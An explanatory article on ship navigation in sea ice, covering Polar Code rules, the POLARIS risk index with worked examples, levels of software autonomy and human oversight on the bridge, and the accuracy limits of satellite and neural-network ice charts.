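# Decision support and autonomy in ship navigation in ice: what human oversight requires

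## How ships navigate in ice and what is automated

Ice navigation means planning and steering a ship's passage through waters that contain sea ice or pieces of glacier ice. Crews do it in the Arctic and Antarctic, and every winter in waters farther from the poles, such as the Baltic and the Gulf of St. Lawrence. They combine ice charts, satellite images, weather forecasts, radar and what they see from the bridge, and much of this information now reaches them through software. Some programs only display the ice. Others forecast its movement, score the risk it poses to a particular ship, propose a route or, in experiments, steer the ship.

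More ships now sail where a crew may need these skills. MarineLink's *Arctic Shipping Increased to Record High in 2025* (2026) reports that 1,812 different ships entered the Arctic waters covered by the Polar Code, the International Maritime Organization's mandatory rules for polar shipping, in 2025. That was 40% more than the roughly 1,300 that did so in 2013. The distance sailed grew faster, from 6.1 million to 11.9 million nautical miles, so the average ship also went about 40% further. These figures include all ships in the area, whether or not they met ice. More than half of the 2025 ships were there in September, when Arctic sea ice is at its smallest extent, and fishing vessels made up 40% of the year's total. Ships that serve mines and gas fields are a better sign of demand for ice navigation. The Yamal gas project in Russia, for example, has 15 carriers built to run all year.

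### Ice and what it does to a ship

Mariners describe sea ice first by its concentration, the share of the sea surface that ice covers, given in tenths. According to *Ice Navigation in Canadian Waters* (2025), the Canadian Coast Guard's official manual for ships in Canadian ice, most vessels can steer slowly around the floes at 6/10 or less without touching many of them. Ice-strengthened ships with enough power should also manage first-year ice at 6/10 to 7/10. An unstrengthened ship with an open-water speed of about 12 knots can get hopelessly stuck in high concentrations of fairly light ice.

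Ice type, the class of ice by age and thickness, matters as much as concentration. New ice is a weak, recent crust. Young ice is 10 to 30 centimetres thick, and first-year ice, the growth of a single winter, runs from 30 centimetres to over 2 metres. Old ice has survived at least one summer's melt, and the oldest of it, multi-year ice, is the hardest sea ice because it contains less salt. Freezing seawater traps brine in small cells, which weaken the ice; in warmer weather the brine drains away, and what refreezes is purer and stronger, as the Canadian Coast Guard explains. A captain therefore learns little from a concentration of 7/10 without knowing the ice type. The International Maritime Organization accepts a method called POLARIS for scoring the ice conditions against the ship's ice class, a rating of how much ice its hull and machinery can withstand.

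Pack ice also drifts, unlike fast ice, which stays fixed to the coast. The usual rule of thumb in Canadian waters is that pack ice moves at about 2% of the wind speed, 30° to the right of the wind's direction. At that rate, a 25-knot wind would move the pack at half a knot. A lead (a passage of open water through the ice) seen on a morning satellite image could be six nautical miles away by evening, if it was still open. Currents and tides also affect the drift, and the Canadian Coast Guard calls the net movement difficult to forecast.

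When wind drives pack ice against a shore, the floes close up until no water is left between them and the whole field comes under pressure. Thicker ice buckles into ridges that extend three or four times as far below the water as above it. Pressure from tides usually passes in one to three hours, while pressure from strong winds tends to last until the wind drops or turns. Ships most often become beset in ice under pressure, which means the surrounding ice holds them so tightly that they cannot manoeuvre. A beset ship drifts with the ice and usually needs an icebreaker to free it. One early sign of besetting is that the ship's track closes completely behind the stern.

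Glacier ice is a separate danger. A growler is a piece of glacier ice less than 5 metres long that floats barely above the surface. It is hard enough to hole a ship, and it returns little radar energy because it is smooth. In good weather a lookout may see one at 2 or 3 nautical miles. In rough seas the distance can shrink to half a mile, which a ship at 12 knots covers in two and a half minutes, and the lookout may miss the growler entirely. A smooth floe can also look like open water on the radar display, and ordinary marine radar cannot distinguish old ice from first-year ice. Any program that relies on the same radar has these limitations too.

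### Handling a ship in ice

The Canadian Coast Guard's first principle of ice navigation is to keep the freedom to manoeuvre. Four rules drawn from experience in higher ice concentrations are to keep moving, even very slowly; to work with the movement and weaknesses of the ice; to avoid excess speed, which almost always ends in damage; and to know how the ship handles. Speed matters because the force of an impact grows with the square of the speed, so going from 8 to 12 knots multiplies the force by (12/8)², or 2.25.

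The advice is to take an open-water route if there is one, even if it is much longer. A ship that must enter the ice should meet the edge of the pack at right angles and at minimum speed, preferably where the ice concentration is lower, and then add power gradually. Inside the pack, the officer follows leads and lighter ice, turns in open patches where possible, and makes sure the ship does not speed up when the ice thins. Backing is dangerous because it exposes the rudder and propeller to the ice, so the ship should back dead slow with the rudder amidships.

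These rules can conflict. A ship that slows too much may stop and become beset, while one that goes fast enough to keep moving may strike old ice too hard. The rule to keep moving also has exceptions, since a ship should not attempt a passage through ice under pressure and may have to stop until the pressure ends. Prudent speed depends on visibility, ice type, concentration, ice class and how quickly the ship can stop. Anyone who writes the rules into a steering program has to decide how to weigh these factors, and the manual's chapter on ship handling contains no formula for doing so.

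### What the Polar Code requires

Under the Polar Code, in force since January 2017, cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more and passenger ships need a Polar Ship Certificate before they enter polar waters (*MGN 637 (M) Amendment 1*, 2025, the British government's guidance on the Code). The certificate puts each ship into one of three categories. Category A ships can operate in at least medium first-year ice, category B ships in at least thin first-year ice, and category C ships in open water or in lighter ice than the other two. Before a ship is certified, its owner or operator must arrange an assessment of the hazards it may meet, including cold, ice and high latitudes, and of the limits these place on the ship.

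The ship must also carry a Polar Water Operational Manual, which sets out the ship's capabilities and limitations to help the master and crew make decisions. Under British law, failing to operate the ship by the manual's procedures is a criminal offence. The voyage plan should cover the conditions of darkness, swell, fog or pressure in which it is unsafe to enter ice, along with a safe speed and a safe distance from icebergs. If a route-planning program computes a track that breaks the limits in these documents, the track is wrong, however short it is.

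The third demand is training. According to *Chapter 12*, a guide to the Code's manning rules by the Arctic Council working group PAME, amendments of November 2016 to the international convention on seafarer training set minimum qualifications for masters and deck officers in polar waters, and basic and advanced courses followed. A ship may also take on an ice navigator, an officer or adviser trained and experienced in handling ships in ice.

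Fishing vessels are the most common ships in the Arctic, but the Code's safety rules did not cover them until 1 January 2026. Those of 24 metres or more must now meet a lighter set of rules on navigation and voyage planning, which includes being able to receive current ice information and to see ice in the dark. The same rules apply to some smaller cargo ships and yachts. Vessels built before 2026 have until January 2027 to comply.

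### How one icebreaker's crew decides

Regulations don't cover much of what a crew does in ice. Thistle, Smith and Veitch (2025) studied this work in *User-centred Analysis to Inform the Development of Ice Navigation Decision Support Technologies*, using unstructured interviews with nine crew members of a Canadian Coast Guard icebreaker about how they plan and follow routes. A research team conducted the interviews during four weeks on board in February 2024, in the Strait of Belle Isle off Newfoundland. The crew members interviewed ranged from captain to cadet. Three had a year or less of experience in ice, and one had more than thirty years.

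Thistle and colleagues used the transcripts to draw up a hierarchical task analysis, a diagram that breaks a job into goals and sub-goals. It has four stages. In appraisal the crew set priorities and gather information on ice, weather, hazards and the ship itself. In planning they chart a route. In execution they roughly follow it while watching the ice by eye, on an ice radar and sometimes from a helicopter. Monitoring runs at the same time and covers fuel, new information and changes of route. The crew update the plan only for major changes, so the ship's actual route can differ from the one on the chart.

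The Canadian Coast Guard uses the same four stages in its advice on passage planning, which builds on international guidelines from 1999. The advice has mariners go through the stages twice, first for the whole voyage while in port or open water, and again in detail near the ice. This overlap makes the stages a reasonable framework for other ships, but it also suggests that the interviews mostly added detail to an existing scheme.

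In the interviews, the crew put safety first, time usually second and cost third. Their descriptions fitted what psychologists call recognition-primed decision-making, in which an experienced person recognises a kind of situation, imagines what would follow from a particular action, and goes ahead if the outcome looks workable, without comparing several options. The researchers inferred this from the interviews and did not test it in an experiment, but it agrees with the weight the crew put on experience. The captain knew, for instance, where ice pressure builds up in a particular bay under a particular wind. Another crew member said, "I just don't have the feel for the vessel like he does." The crew may lose some of this knowledge if the captain leaves.

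Charting was clumsier, partly because the crew plotted each route both on paper and on ECDIS, the ship's electronic chart display, and the two copies could differ. They did this because the electronic charts for some of their working areas lacked detail. The ship's ECDIS also could not lay ice charts, satellite images or weather over the navigational chart, so a navigator had to read the ice in one place, remember where it lay, and set waypoints in another. *Ice Navigation and the Electronic Age*, an undated essay in Hydro International, describes a similar limitation. Its author, writing as a practitioner, knew of no way to lay ice maps over electronic charts but saw no technical reason against it. Thistle and colleagues note that other systems can overlay weather, so part of the problem was this ship's equipment.

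The missing overlay also affects officers who did not draw the route. Thistle and colleagues point out that ECDIS shows the planned route without the information used to plan it. An officer who comes on watch at midnight sees the route but not the ice ridge it was meant to avoid, and cannot easily judge whether the detour is still needed.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to merchant ships. The study covers one crew at one time, on a ship designed to go into ice and under no pressure to make a profit. The crew could leave the planned route without asking anyone ashore, which they named as a difference from commercial shipping.

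### What software can take over

Software can do part of the work at every stage.

| Stage | What the crew does | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Appraisal | Sets priorities; gathers ice, weather and chart information | Chart the ice from satellite images, forecast it, score its risk to the ship |
| Planning | Chooses waypoints and charts the route | Compute a route and propose it |
| Execution | Follows the route roughly, adjusting speed and heading to the ice | Advise on the next manoeuvre, or steer |
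| Monitoring | Watches progress, fuel and new information; revises the plan | Compare the passage with the plan and warn of changes |

Some of the work in the middle column has no automated counterpart in the right column. People set the priorities, which are different for a rescue than for a quiet night passage. The captain's knowledge of a bay is not in any data set unless someone has entered it. Planners must also make sure the water along the best track through the ice is deep enough, which a program that considers only ice will not check. The Canadian Coast Guard has mariners transfer the track to large-scale charts and check the depths, but as of March 2021, only 15% of Canada's Arctic reporting area had adequate depth data.

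Practitioners have been most sceptical about automating execution. The Hydro International essay says that an experienced navigator reads clues in the ice that no sensor detects, and that no artificial intelligence will ever replace that experience. The claim about clues rests on long practice, but the essay offers no test for its prediction about artificial intelligence. It does support using instruments for monitoring. On a very large ship, the bridge may be so far from the bow that nobody there feels a damaging impact, and strain gauges in the hull could sound an alarm.

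The amount of authority the software has is separate from the stage at which it works. When a ship approaches a belt of ridged ice, software that only informs the officer displays the belt, and the officer works out what to do. Software that makes recommendations also proposes a course around the belt, which the officer can accept, alter or refuse. Both are decision support systems, since a person still decides and acts. With supervised action, the software turns the ship while an officer watches and stands ready to take over. When software acts alone, it turns the ship without anyone needing to watch. This is an autonomous function, which its makers have designed and verified to determine control actions without human intervention under specified conditions. The MASS Code, a non-mandatory international safety code for autonomous ships, took effect in July 2026.

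These degrees describe functions, so one ship can have several at once, such as a display that informs, a planner that recommends and an autopilot that steers. People may not use a function as it was designed. If a tired officer accepts every proposed course without checking it, a program built to recommend courses is in practice deciding them. This tendency to trust a machine's advice, or its lack of a warning, over other available evidence is called automation bias.

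Human oversight is the ability of responsible people to understand a system's output, check its decisions, and intervene or override in time. Having someone on the bridge does not guarantee any of this. Understanding a route is hard when the display omits the ice data used to compute it. Checking the route requires evidence the program did not use, because an officer who compares it with the same ice chart will miss any error in the chart. An officer may have hours to question a route before the ship reaches the ice, but has at most two and a half minutes to respond to a growler sighted half a mile ahead at 12 knots, and needs part of that time to notice that the software has not reacted.

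A route planner typically compares many possible tracks and returns the one with the best calculated score, whereas the icebreaker's crew imagined one course of action and considered whether it would work. An officer who has to approve the computed track cannot retrace the comparison, and will probably picture the ship on that track and look for problems, as navigators already do. How well that works depends on how much ice the officer has seen, and a third of the crew in the icebreaker study had a year's experience or less.

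## Deciding whether a ship may enter the ice

A master approaching ice first has to decide whether the ship should enter it. The Polar Code allows several methods of setting a ship's limits in ice, and the Polar Ship Certificate should name the one in use. One is the Polar Operational Limit Assessment Risk Indexing System (POLARIS), which appears in the appendix of a circular from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), *Guidance on Methodologies for Assessing Operational Capabilities and Limitations in Ice* (2016). IMO issued it as interim guidance and planned to review it four years after the Code took effect. Transport Canada's *Guidelines for Assessing Ice Operational Risk* (2025), for ships in Canada's Arctic waters, still contain the same risk values as the 2016 circular.

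POLARIS expresses the ice conditions in an area as a single number, the risk index outcome (RIO). The arithmetic is easy enough to do by hand on the bridge, and a program can repeat it for every cell of an ice map.

### How POLARIS works

The user begins with an ice regime, an area where the mix of ice types and open water is fairly even. For each ice type, a table gives a risk index value (RIV) that depends on the ship's ice class. Ice-free water is worth 3 for every ship. The heaviest multi-year ice is worth 1 for the strongest ships and −8 for ships with no ice strengthening. The RIO is the sum of these values, each multiplied by the concentration of its ice type in tenths:

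RIO = (C₁ × RIV₁) + (C₂ × RIV₂) + … + (Cₙ × RIVₙ)

The concentrations must add up to ten, so ice-free water makes up whatever the ice leaves.

The strongest ships have a Polar Class. PC1 ships can work all year in all polar waters, while PC7 ships are meant for summer and autumn voyages in thin first-year ice. The table then lists the Baltic classes IA Super, IA, IB and IC, followed by ships with no ice strengthening.

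An error of one tenth in the ice estimate can change the decision. Suppose a PC7 ship meets a mix of thin first-year ice, 50 to 70 centimetres thick, and thick first-year ice of more than 120 centimetres. For this ship, the thin ice has a value of +1 and the thick ice −2. If the mix is 7/10 thin and 3/10 thick, the RIO is (7 × 1) + (3 × −2) = +1, and the ship may operate normally. If it is 6/10 thin and 4/10 thick, the RIO is (6 × 1) + (4 × −2) = −2, and the ship should slow to 3 knots or stay out.

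The same two mixtures give very different scores for other ships:

| Ice class | Value, thin ice | Value, thick ice | RIO at 7/10 and 3/10 | RIO at 6/10 and 4/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC4 | 2 | 1 | +17 | +16 |
| PC6 | 1 | −1 | +4 | +2 |
| PC7 | 1 | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| IA Super | 1 | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| IA | 0 | −3 | −9 | −12 |
| None | −3 | −6 | −39 | −42 |

Errors in ice data distort the Risk Index Outcome (RIO) more for ships with less ice strengthening. If a chart shows one tenth of thick first-year ice as open water, the RIO will be 2 points too high for a PC4 ship, 5 for a PC7 ship and 9 for a ship with no ice strengthening.

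### From the score to a decision

IMO and Canada attach different consequences to the same numbers.

| RIO | IMO: PC1 to PC7 | IMO: other ships | Canada: PC3 to PC7 | Canada: other ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or more | Normal operation | Normal operation | Normal operation | Normal operation |
| −10 to below 0 | Elevated operational risk | Special consideration | Entry only if the ship's manual allows it and the crew follow its measures | No entry |
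| Below −10 | Special consideration | Special consideration | No entry | No entry |

At elevated risk, IMO recommends a limit of 5 knots for classes PC3 to PC5 and 3 knots for weaker ones. A ship that would be hard to steer at the reduced speed should avoid the ice. IMO's circular also lists limits of 11 knots for PC1 and 8 for PC2, although neither class can score below zero with the circular's own values. Special consideration means that the officers should use extreme caution and follow the procedures in the ship's operational manual. A voyage plan should avoid ice in this category altogether.

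The PC7 and IA Super ships in the example both score −2 in the heavier mixture. Under the circular, the PC7 ship may continue at 3 knots, while the IA Super ship is subject to special consideration. In the Canadian Arctic, the IA Super ship may not enter this ice. A display that shows only the score omits the ship's class and the local rule, which also determine whether the ship may enter.

The Polar Water Operational Manual adapts these limits to the particular ship. According to IMO, it should contain the speed limits for elevated risk, the procedures for special consideration, a safe distance from glacier ice, and practical examples of the calculation. If a voyage plan includes any elevated-risk ice, the manual should also contain a contingency plan for it. An owner can adjust the speed limits using ice trials or measurements of the load on the hull, so two PC7 ships may have different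 limits. A program that uses the default figures would then be wrong for one of them. Some ships with no ice class have certificates that limit them to ice-free waters, and a positive score does not permit these ships to enter ice.

### Melting ice, thin ice and icebreakers

Warm weather weakens some types of ice, and the circular has a second table of values for decayed ice. For a PC7 ship, thick first-year ice then counts as −1 instead of −2, which raises the 6/10 and 4/10 mixture from −2 to +2. The crew may use this table only after qualified people on board have confirmed the decay. A program that switched tables by the date or the air temperature alone would break this rule. Transport Canada adds that reports of decay are inconsistent.

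The operator may also use milder values for medium first-year ice less than 1 metre thick and for multi-year ice less than 2.5 metres thick, but only when confident of the thickness. Neither category appears on ice charts, and even experienced mariners find it hard to tell second-year ice from older ice. A program that has only a chart should therefore use the harsher value.

The crew of a ship following an icebreaker calculate its RIO from the ice immediately ahead of it, which is the broken track plus any unbroken ice at the sides if the ship is wider than the icebreaker. The icebreaker's crew calculate a separate RIO for their own ship, and if that falls below zero, both crews should reconsider the escort. When planners use historical ice data, IMO allows them to add 10 to the escorted ship's RIO, which would turn −2 into +8. But 10 is an average, and the right figure can vary a great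 deal. Nobody may add it once the ship is under way, so software needs to stop adding it then.

### What the score leaves out

Because the RIO is a sum, open water can offset dangerous ice in the score. A PC7 ship in 5/10 open water and 5/10 multi-year ice scores (5 × 3) + (5 × −3) = 0, which counts as normal operation. A ship with no ice strengthening scores +8 in 8/10 open water and 2/10 heavy multi-year ice. This makes sense as long as the crew can see the floes and steer around them. In fog or darkness they may not see them in time, but the score stays the same. Transport Canada warns that a normal-operation score can give a false sense of the ice conditions or of the ship's ability. It also says that multi-year ice causes most ice damage to ships in the Arctic.

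The formula also has no term for ice pressure, ridges or floe size. *Validation of the New Risk Based Design Approaches (POLARIS)* (Kujala, Kämäräinen and Suominen, 2019) includes all three in the minimum needed to describe an ice field. A PC4 ship in thick first-year ice scores +10 whether the ice is slack or under pressure, although pressure could trap the ship. An older study published by the Nippon Foundation added a pressure correction to a different ice index. The correction depended on the length of the ship's straight-sided middle section, where pressure has most of its effect.

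A ship should keep the distance from glacier ice set in its manual, whatever the RIO. The RIO doesn't account for visibility, weather or the crew's skill, so the people on board have to judge these. It also covers the danger to the ship but not the harm that would follow, so a loaded oil tanker and an empty one of the same class get the same number. *A comprehensive approach to scenario-based risk* (Bergström, Browne and colleagues, 2022) proposes an extended POLARIS that accounts for the size of the consequences.

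### How the score compares with real voyages

Kujala and colleagues checked POLARIS against data from two ships with strain gauges on their hulls. The research ship SA Agulhas II sailed in Antarctic ice between December 2013 and February 2014, while observers recorded the ice, usually every 10 minutes. The tanker MT Uikku crossed the Kara Sea, north of Russia, with icebreakers in April and May 1998. The researchers used the ice records to calculate the POLARIS scores that ships of several classes would have received. In the Antarctic, a PC3 ship would have scored above zero most of the time, a PC5 ship would have fallen to −20 at times, and an IA Super ship would have come close to −40. They concluded that PC3 suited the Antarctic and that PC6 was enough behind an icebreaker in the Kara Sea.

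The measured loads led to the same two classes. A master's thesis by Kurmiste (2016) used them to estimate the greatest load each hull would meet in its lifetime, then compared it with the strength of hull frames built to different classes. Kujala and colleagues call the agreement strong evidence that POLARIS gives reliable estimates.

It is good evidence for choosing an ice class for a region, but less useful for judging whether, for example, +1 is much safer than −2 on a particular day, because the risk values are relative and IMO attaches no probability of damage to any score. SA Agulhas II, itself a PC5 ship, got through the ice that scored −20, though it got stuck several times and had to ram its way forward. The Kara Sea result is weaker because the researchers added the planning allowance of 10 to scores for ice the tanker had actually met. Both tests also relied on people watching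 the ice from the ship, so they do not show how well a score calculated from a satellite chart would predict risk.

*Integrating Regional Ice Charts and Copernicus Sea Ice Products for Navigation Risk* (2025) compared scores with ship movements in Alaskan waters. Negative scores were common among ships with no ice strengthening, and several vessels exceeded the recommended speeds at 40% to 100% of their recorded positions. These results show that ships do not always follow the guidance, but they do not show that the ships came to harm. Some ships may have been following leads too narrow to appear in the ice data, and the scores depended critically on the choice of ice data set. A project listed on PAME's *POLARIS* page is meant to collect information from ships that use the method, which could help show how well it works in practice.

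### Canada's older rules

Canada has used calendar dates to control entry to its Arctic waters since the 1970s. Its Zone Date System divides these waters into 16 zones and sets when each type of ship may enter each one. In zone 16, which historically has the lightest ice, an IA Super ship may enter from 20 June to 20 November and a ship with no ice strengthening from 1 July to 31 October.

Anyone can check the system's dates without ice data. Transport Canada calls the system simple and predictable but rigid. In a year of severe ice, an inexperienced operator might attempt a voyage far beyond the ship's capabilities because the dates allow it. The dates can also keep ships out of open water when ice is light.

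The Arctic Ice Regime Shipping System (AIRSS), which followed in 1996, lets ships enter outside the dates if the ice they meet is light enough. Its formula has the same form as the one in POLARIS, which drew on AIRSS and the Russian Ice Certificate. But the values are different, and under AIRSS any result below zero prohibits entry. AIRSS also lowers the value for an ice type by 1 when ridging has deformed at least 3/10 of that type's area and ice covers at least 6/10 of the sea.

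Outside the permitted dates, Polar Class ships and all ships built since 2017 must use POLARIS, while older ships of other classes may use either system. Transport Canada expects only minor differences between the two systems, but they differ greatly in the worked example. For an IA Super ship, AIRSS assigns 2 to the thin ice and −1 to the thick ice, so the mixture of 6/10 thin and 4/10 thick ice gives (6 × 2) + (4 × −1) = +8, and the ship may enter. POLARIS gives −2, so Canada forbids entry. If enough of both ice types were ridged, AIRSS would also give −2.

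A master who plans to enter outside the dates must also send Transport Canada a message listing each ice regime expected on the route and its score. The department's *Arctic Ice Regime Shipping System (AIRSS) Standard* contains a template. Transport Canada acknowledges the message, but the master remains responsible for the ship.

### When software computes the score

Programmers make choices about the ice data before the program adds anything up. In *POLARIS-based Assessment of Operational Limitation in the Arctic Ocean*, Matsuzawa and Akane (2025) tried three ways of converting the same modelled ice into POLARIS ice types for Mirai II, a Japanese PC4 research ship then under construction. One method identified second-year ice by its age, and another used only thickness. Under both methods, the ship could at times sail near the North Pole and even cross between Asia and Europe.

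The remaining method also used the age of the ice but lowered the value of second-year ice from the official 0 to −1, which changes the score for a solid cover of second-year ice from 0 to −10. As a result, scores in large areas north of 80°N stayed negative even in the month with the least ice. The researchers found the stricter map convincing for this ship, but said that the combination of model and score still needed checking against measurements.

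The table of values can also be wrong. Matsuzawa and Akane reprint a version from a 2017 paper by Zhang and colleagues, and for weaker ships many of its values indicate less risk than IMO's. The PC4 row is correct, so the results for Mirai II are unaffected. But a ship with no ice strengthening, in 6/10 open water and 4/10 thick first-year ice, would score +2 with the reprinted table and −6 with IMO's.

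Weekly averaging can hide days with worse scores. The data set from *Arctic PASSION*, a European research project, bases its weekly scores on the mean ice concentration and the most frequent ice type in each map cell. If a fully covered cell had the thin ice from the worked example for five days and the thick ice for two, the weekly score for a PC7 ship would be +10, even though the score on the two thick-ice days was −20. Weekly values are useful for comparing seasons, but a master about to enter the ice needs current ones. Fleming (2024), in slides on an Arctic shipping-risk service, lists timeliness among the "significant limitations" of RIO maps made from ice charts.

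A master who sees only a colour or a number cannot find any of these problems. To recompute the score, the master needs the ice types and their concentrations, the ship's ice class and the table of values. The display should also show the source and time of the ice data, and whether the program has applied decayed-ice values, a thinner-ice category or the escort allowance, since any of these adjustments can turn a negative score positive.

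The master should also be able to change the inputs. If the chart shows 6/10 thin and 4/10 thick ice but the officers see 7/10 and 3/10 from the bridge, entering their figures should change the score from −2 to +1. Transport Canada tells crews that charts are no substitute for what they observe from the bridge. A program could also repeat the calculation with one tenth shifted from thin to thick ice, and then the reverse, and warn the crew if either shift changes the decision.

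The law partly determines whether an automatic planner may treat the score as a hard limit. IMO says that no method based on its guidance should be used as a "Go/No Go" tool, and leaves the decision to qualified people on board. In the Canadian Arctic, however, a planner must reject ice that the ship may not legally enter. Elsewhere, it can reasonably exclude special-consideration ice from a first plan, since IMO advises avoiding such ice when planning, provided that the master can see what the program excluded and why. The limits in the paper by Zhang and colleagues are too lenient for weak ships, because they close an area only when the RIO is below −10, whereas special consideration begins just below zero for a ship with no ice class.

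A hard limit should only be used to rule ice out. A positive score cannot approve a route, because the score does not account for growlers, pressure or fog. Even a limit that only rules ice out can cause trouble once the ship is under way. If the ice around the ship changes and the score falls from −8 to −11, a planner that rejects all ice with that score would offer the master no way out. Canadian rules also allow a ship to enter a zone outside the permitted dates to save life or prevent the loss of a vessel, once the master has sent a message. The master therefore needs to be able to override the limit at once, and the program should keep showing the score afterwards.

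## Checking the ice charts and forecasts

A risk score depends on data about ice types and concentrations, which come mostly from satellites for ice beyond the horizon. A satellite records an image, an analyst or a program turns it into a chart, a forecast may predict how the ice will change, and someone sends the result to the ship. Any of these steps can introduce an error that a navigator cannot see on the finished map.

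### What the satellite measures

Ice services rely mainly on synthetic aperture radar, which sends microwave pulses to the surface and records how much energy comes back. *Arctic-SAR* (2026), which presents a set of images from two satellite systems, calls it the primary sensor for operational ice mapping. The radar works through cloud and in the polar night, and the pixels in its images can be less than 100 metres across.

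The strength of the echo depends largely on the roughness of the surface. Calm water reflects the pulses away from the satellite and looks dark. Wind raises small waves that scatter some of the energy back, so rough water can look as bright as ice. Smooth new ice can look as dark as calm water. *Enhancing sea ice segmentation in Sentinel-1 images with atrous convolutions* (2023) describes this ambiguity as a key challenge for automated mapping, and notes that the echo also varies with the conditions and the angle of the radar beam. Alkaee Taleghan and Barrett (2026) explain in *Uncertainty-Aware Sea-Ice Type Mapping with Multiple Ice Charts* that melting changes the surface of first-year ice, which can then resemble open water.

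Ice type is harder to identify than the presence of ice, because the radar does not measure thickness. Analysts infer the age of the ice from its appearance and location and the time of year, and age is only a rough guide to thickness.

Some satellites also carry microwave radiometers, which measure radiation given off by the surface. According to the European Space Agency page *Copernicus Sentinel-1 and deep learning help advance sea ice information service*, these instruments separate sea from ice clearly in any weather, but in less detail than radar. AMSR2, a Japanese radiometer, covers the Arctic every day with pixels from 3 by 5 kilometres to 35 by 62 kilometres. Stokholm, Buus-Hinkler and colleagues (2024), in *The AutoICE Challenge*, consider this too coarse for tactical navigation. Radiometer maps are also less accurate near coasts and the ice edge, where one pixel can mix land, water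 and ice. *A prior-regularised heteroscedastic ResUNet for fusing passive-microwave sea-ice concentration products* (2026) lists melt ponds as another cause of error. Many products therefore combine radar and radiometer data.

### What an analyst's chart contains

Analysts at the national ice services outline areas of similar ice and give each one a code. The code contains the total concentration and up to three ice types, with a concentration for each. It does not show where each type is within the area. If the code for an area 30 miles long includes 2/10 old ice, the old floes could be spread evenly or packed into the part that the ship will cross.

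The boundaries are usually accurate, but the areas inside them are large and each gets a single description. The services sometimes outline more ice than is present, to be safe. Research cited by Stokholm and colleagues suggests that analysts' concentration estimates can differ by 20 percentage points on average, and by up to 60. In the earlier example of a PC7 ship, a change of one tenth, or 10 percentage points, reversed the decision.

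The services disagree even more about ice type. Alkaee Taleghan and Barrett collected 404 radar scenes from 2025, each charted by at least two of four ice services, and compared the charts pixel by pixel. Among pixels where the services gave the same concentration, 57.7% had incompatible ice types. When the researchers converted the ice types to thickness, charts from the Danish Meteorological Institute and the US National Ice Center differed by a mean of 27 centimetres. The American centre's charts were also more detailed, with 177 ice areas outlined per scene compared with the Danish institute's 27. A navigator who switches from one service's chart to another's may therefore see an apparent change in the ice that is due only to the change of analyst.

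### How a network labels an image

A segmentation network is a program that labels every pixel of an image. Many ice-mapping programs use the U-Net design. The first half of the network condenses the image step by step into coarser summaries of its textures and shapes. The second half rebuilds a full-size map from these summaries, using direct links to the earlier steps to recover fine detail. The final layer scores each pixel for every class, such as open water or old ice, and the map shows the highest-scoring class.

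Developers train the network on radar images paired with analysts' charts, adjusting it to reduce the difference between its output and the charts. The network therefore learns to reproduce the charts, including the analysts' habits. Alkaee Taleghan and Barrett trained separate networks on charts from the Danish and American services. The networks' maps differed in mean ice thickness by 21 centimetres, and the charts differed in the same direction.

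A single pixel is rarely enough to tell ice from water, so the network also needs the surrounding area as input. The University of Waterloo team that won the AutoICE Challenge, a competition in automatic ice charting, reduced the resolution of the radar images tenfold, so that a training patch of 256 by 256 pixels covered about 205 kilometres on each side instead of 20. Stokholm and colleagues report that the team's scores for ice concentration and type fell by 7.3% and 6.5% without this step. But each pixel is then 800 metres wide, so small floes blur together.

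The team also gave its network the latitude, longitude and month of each image. Removing these inputs lowered performance on ice type by 9.1%. Place and season are useful clues, since multi-year ice drifts down Greenland's eastern coast and is less common off the western one. But a network that relies on them could mistake an old floe for younger ice where old ice is unusual, and the crew may also least expect it there. The competition did not measure this plausible cause of error.

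### What a high average score can hide

The AutoICE Challenge ran from November 2022 to April 2023, and Stokholm and colleagues published unusually detailed results. The organisers supplied 513 training scenes from the Canadian and Greenlandic Arctic, with ice charts from the two national services, and withheld the charts for another 20 scenes as a test. The scenes dated from 2018 to 2021. Thirty-four teams submitted maps of ice concentration, ice type and floe size.

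The organisers scored concentration with R², which falls as the squared differences between map and chart grow. They scored ice type and floe size with F1, which combines how often a label is correct with how much of that class the network finds. Concentration and ice type each made up 40% of the final score and floe size 20%. The Waterloo team won with 86.39%. Its paper, *MMSeaIce*, reports 92.0% for concentration and 88.6% for ice type. *Enhancing and Interpreting Deep Learning for Sea Ice Charting* describes a later network that reached a combined score of 87.3%.

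The averages for the top five teams show where the errors were:

| Class on the analyst's chart | Pixels that the networks labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Open water | 98.65% |
| Ice of any concentration, labelled as ice | 94.98% |
| Thick first-year ice | 75.92% |
| Old ice | 42.11% |
| Icebergs | 13.87% |

The networks often labelled old ice as thick first-year ice, which raises a PC7 ship's RIO by one point for every tenth of multi-year ice mislabelled. Results for old ice varied widely between teams, so the average does not show how well the winning team did. But the ice-type score weights each class by its number of pixels, so rare ice has little effect on it. If old ice made up 2% of a map, a network could mislabel all of it and still label 98% of the pixels correctly.

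R² can hide errors at low concentrations in a similar way. Because it squares the errors, a mistake of five tenths counts 25 times as much as a mistake of one tenth. The networks labelled nearly half the pixels charted at 1/10 ice as open water, but this lowered their R² only slightly. For a ship with no ice strengthening, the difference between no ice and a little ice may be the most important one on the map.

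Many of the errors were near the ice edge. In a scene of Hudson Bay from July 2018, all five networks identified the main ice type as thick first-year ice but disagreed about where the ice ended. In another scene, off eastern Greenland, several networks mapped open water where the analyst had charted scattered old ice. Stokholm and colleagues do not consider this a serious error, since most of that area was water and the chart was coarse. That is fair when comparing maps, but a ship moving at open-water speed could still hit one of the old floes.

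The test also had weaknesses that probably made the winner look better than it was. Twenty scenes cannot cover the Arctic's range of ice conditions, and the Waterloo team tuned its network on scenes chosen to resemble the test scenes in place and date. The rules allowed this, but Stokholm and colleagues say it could have raised the team's score.

### What the ice services run

Analysts still produce the main ice charts, but automatic systems now produce ice maps too. The Danish Meteorological Institute (DMI) runs the ASIP system, which combines radar and radiometer data. *Arctic sea Ice observations from satellite SAR and PMW data* describes it as mapping ice concentration, ice type and floe size in near-real time, with an estimate of uncertainty. Copernicus Marine, the European Union's ocean data service, has offered a daily map of Antarctic ice concentration since March 2022.

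DMI warns users that the method is still under development. Strong wind and noise in the satellite sensor can make the map show ice where there is none, and the method has limitations in fjords. If an automatic chart shows a patch of ice in otherwise open water, it is therefore worth checking the wind record for the time of the image.

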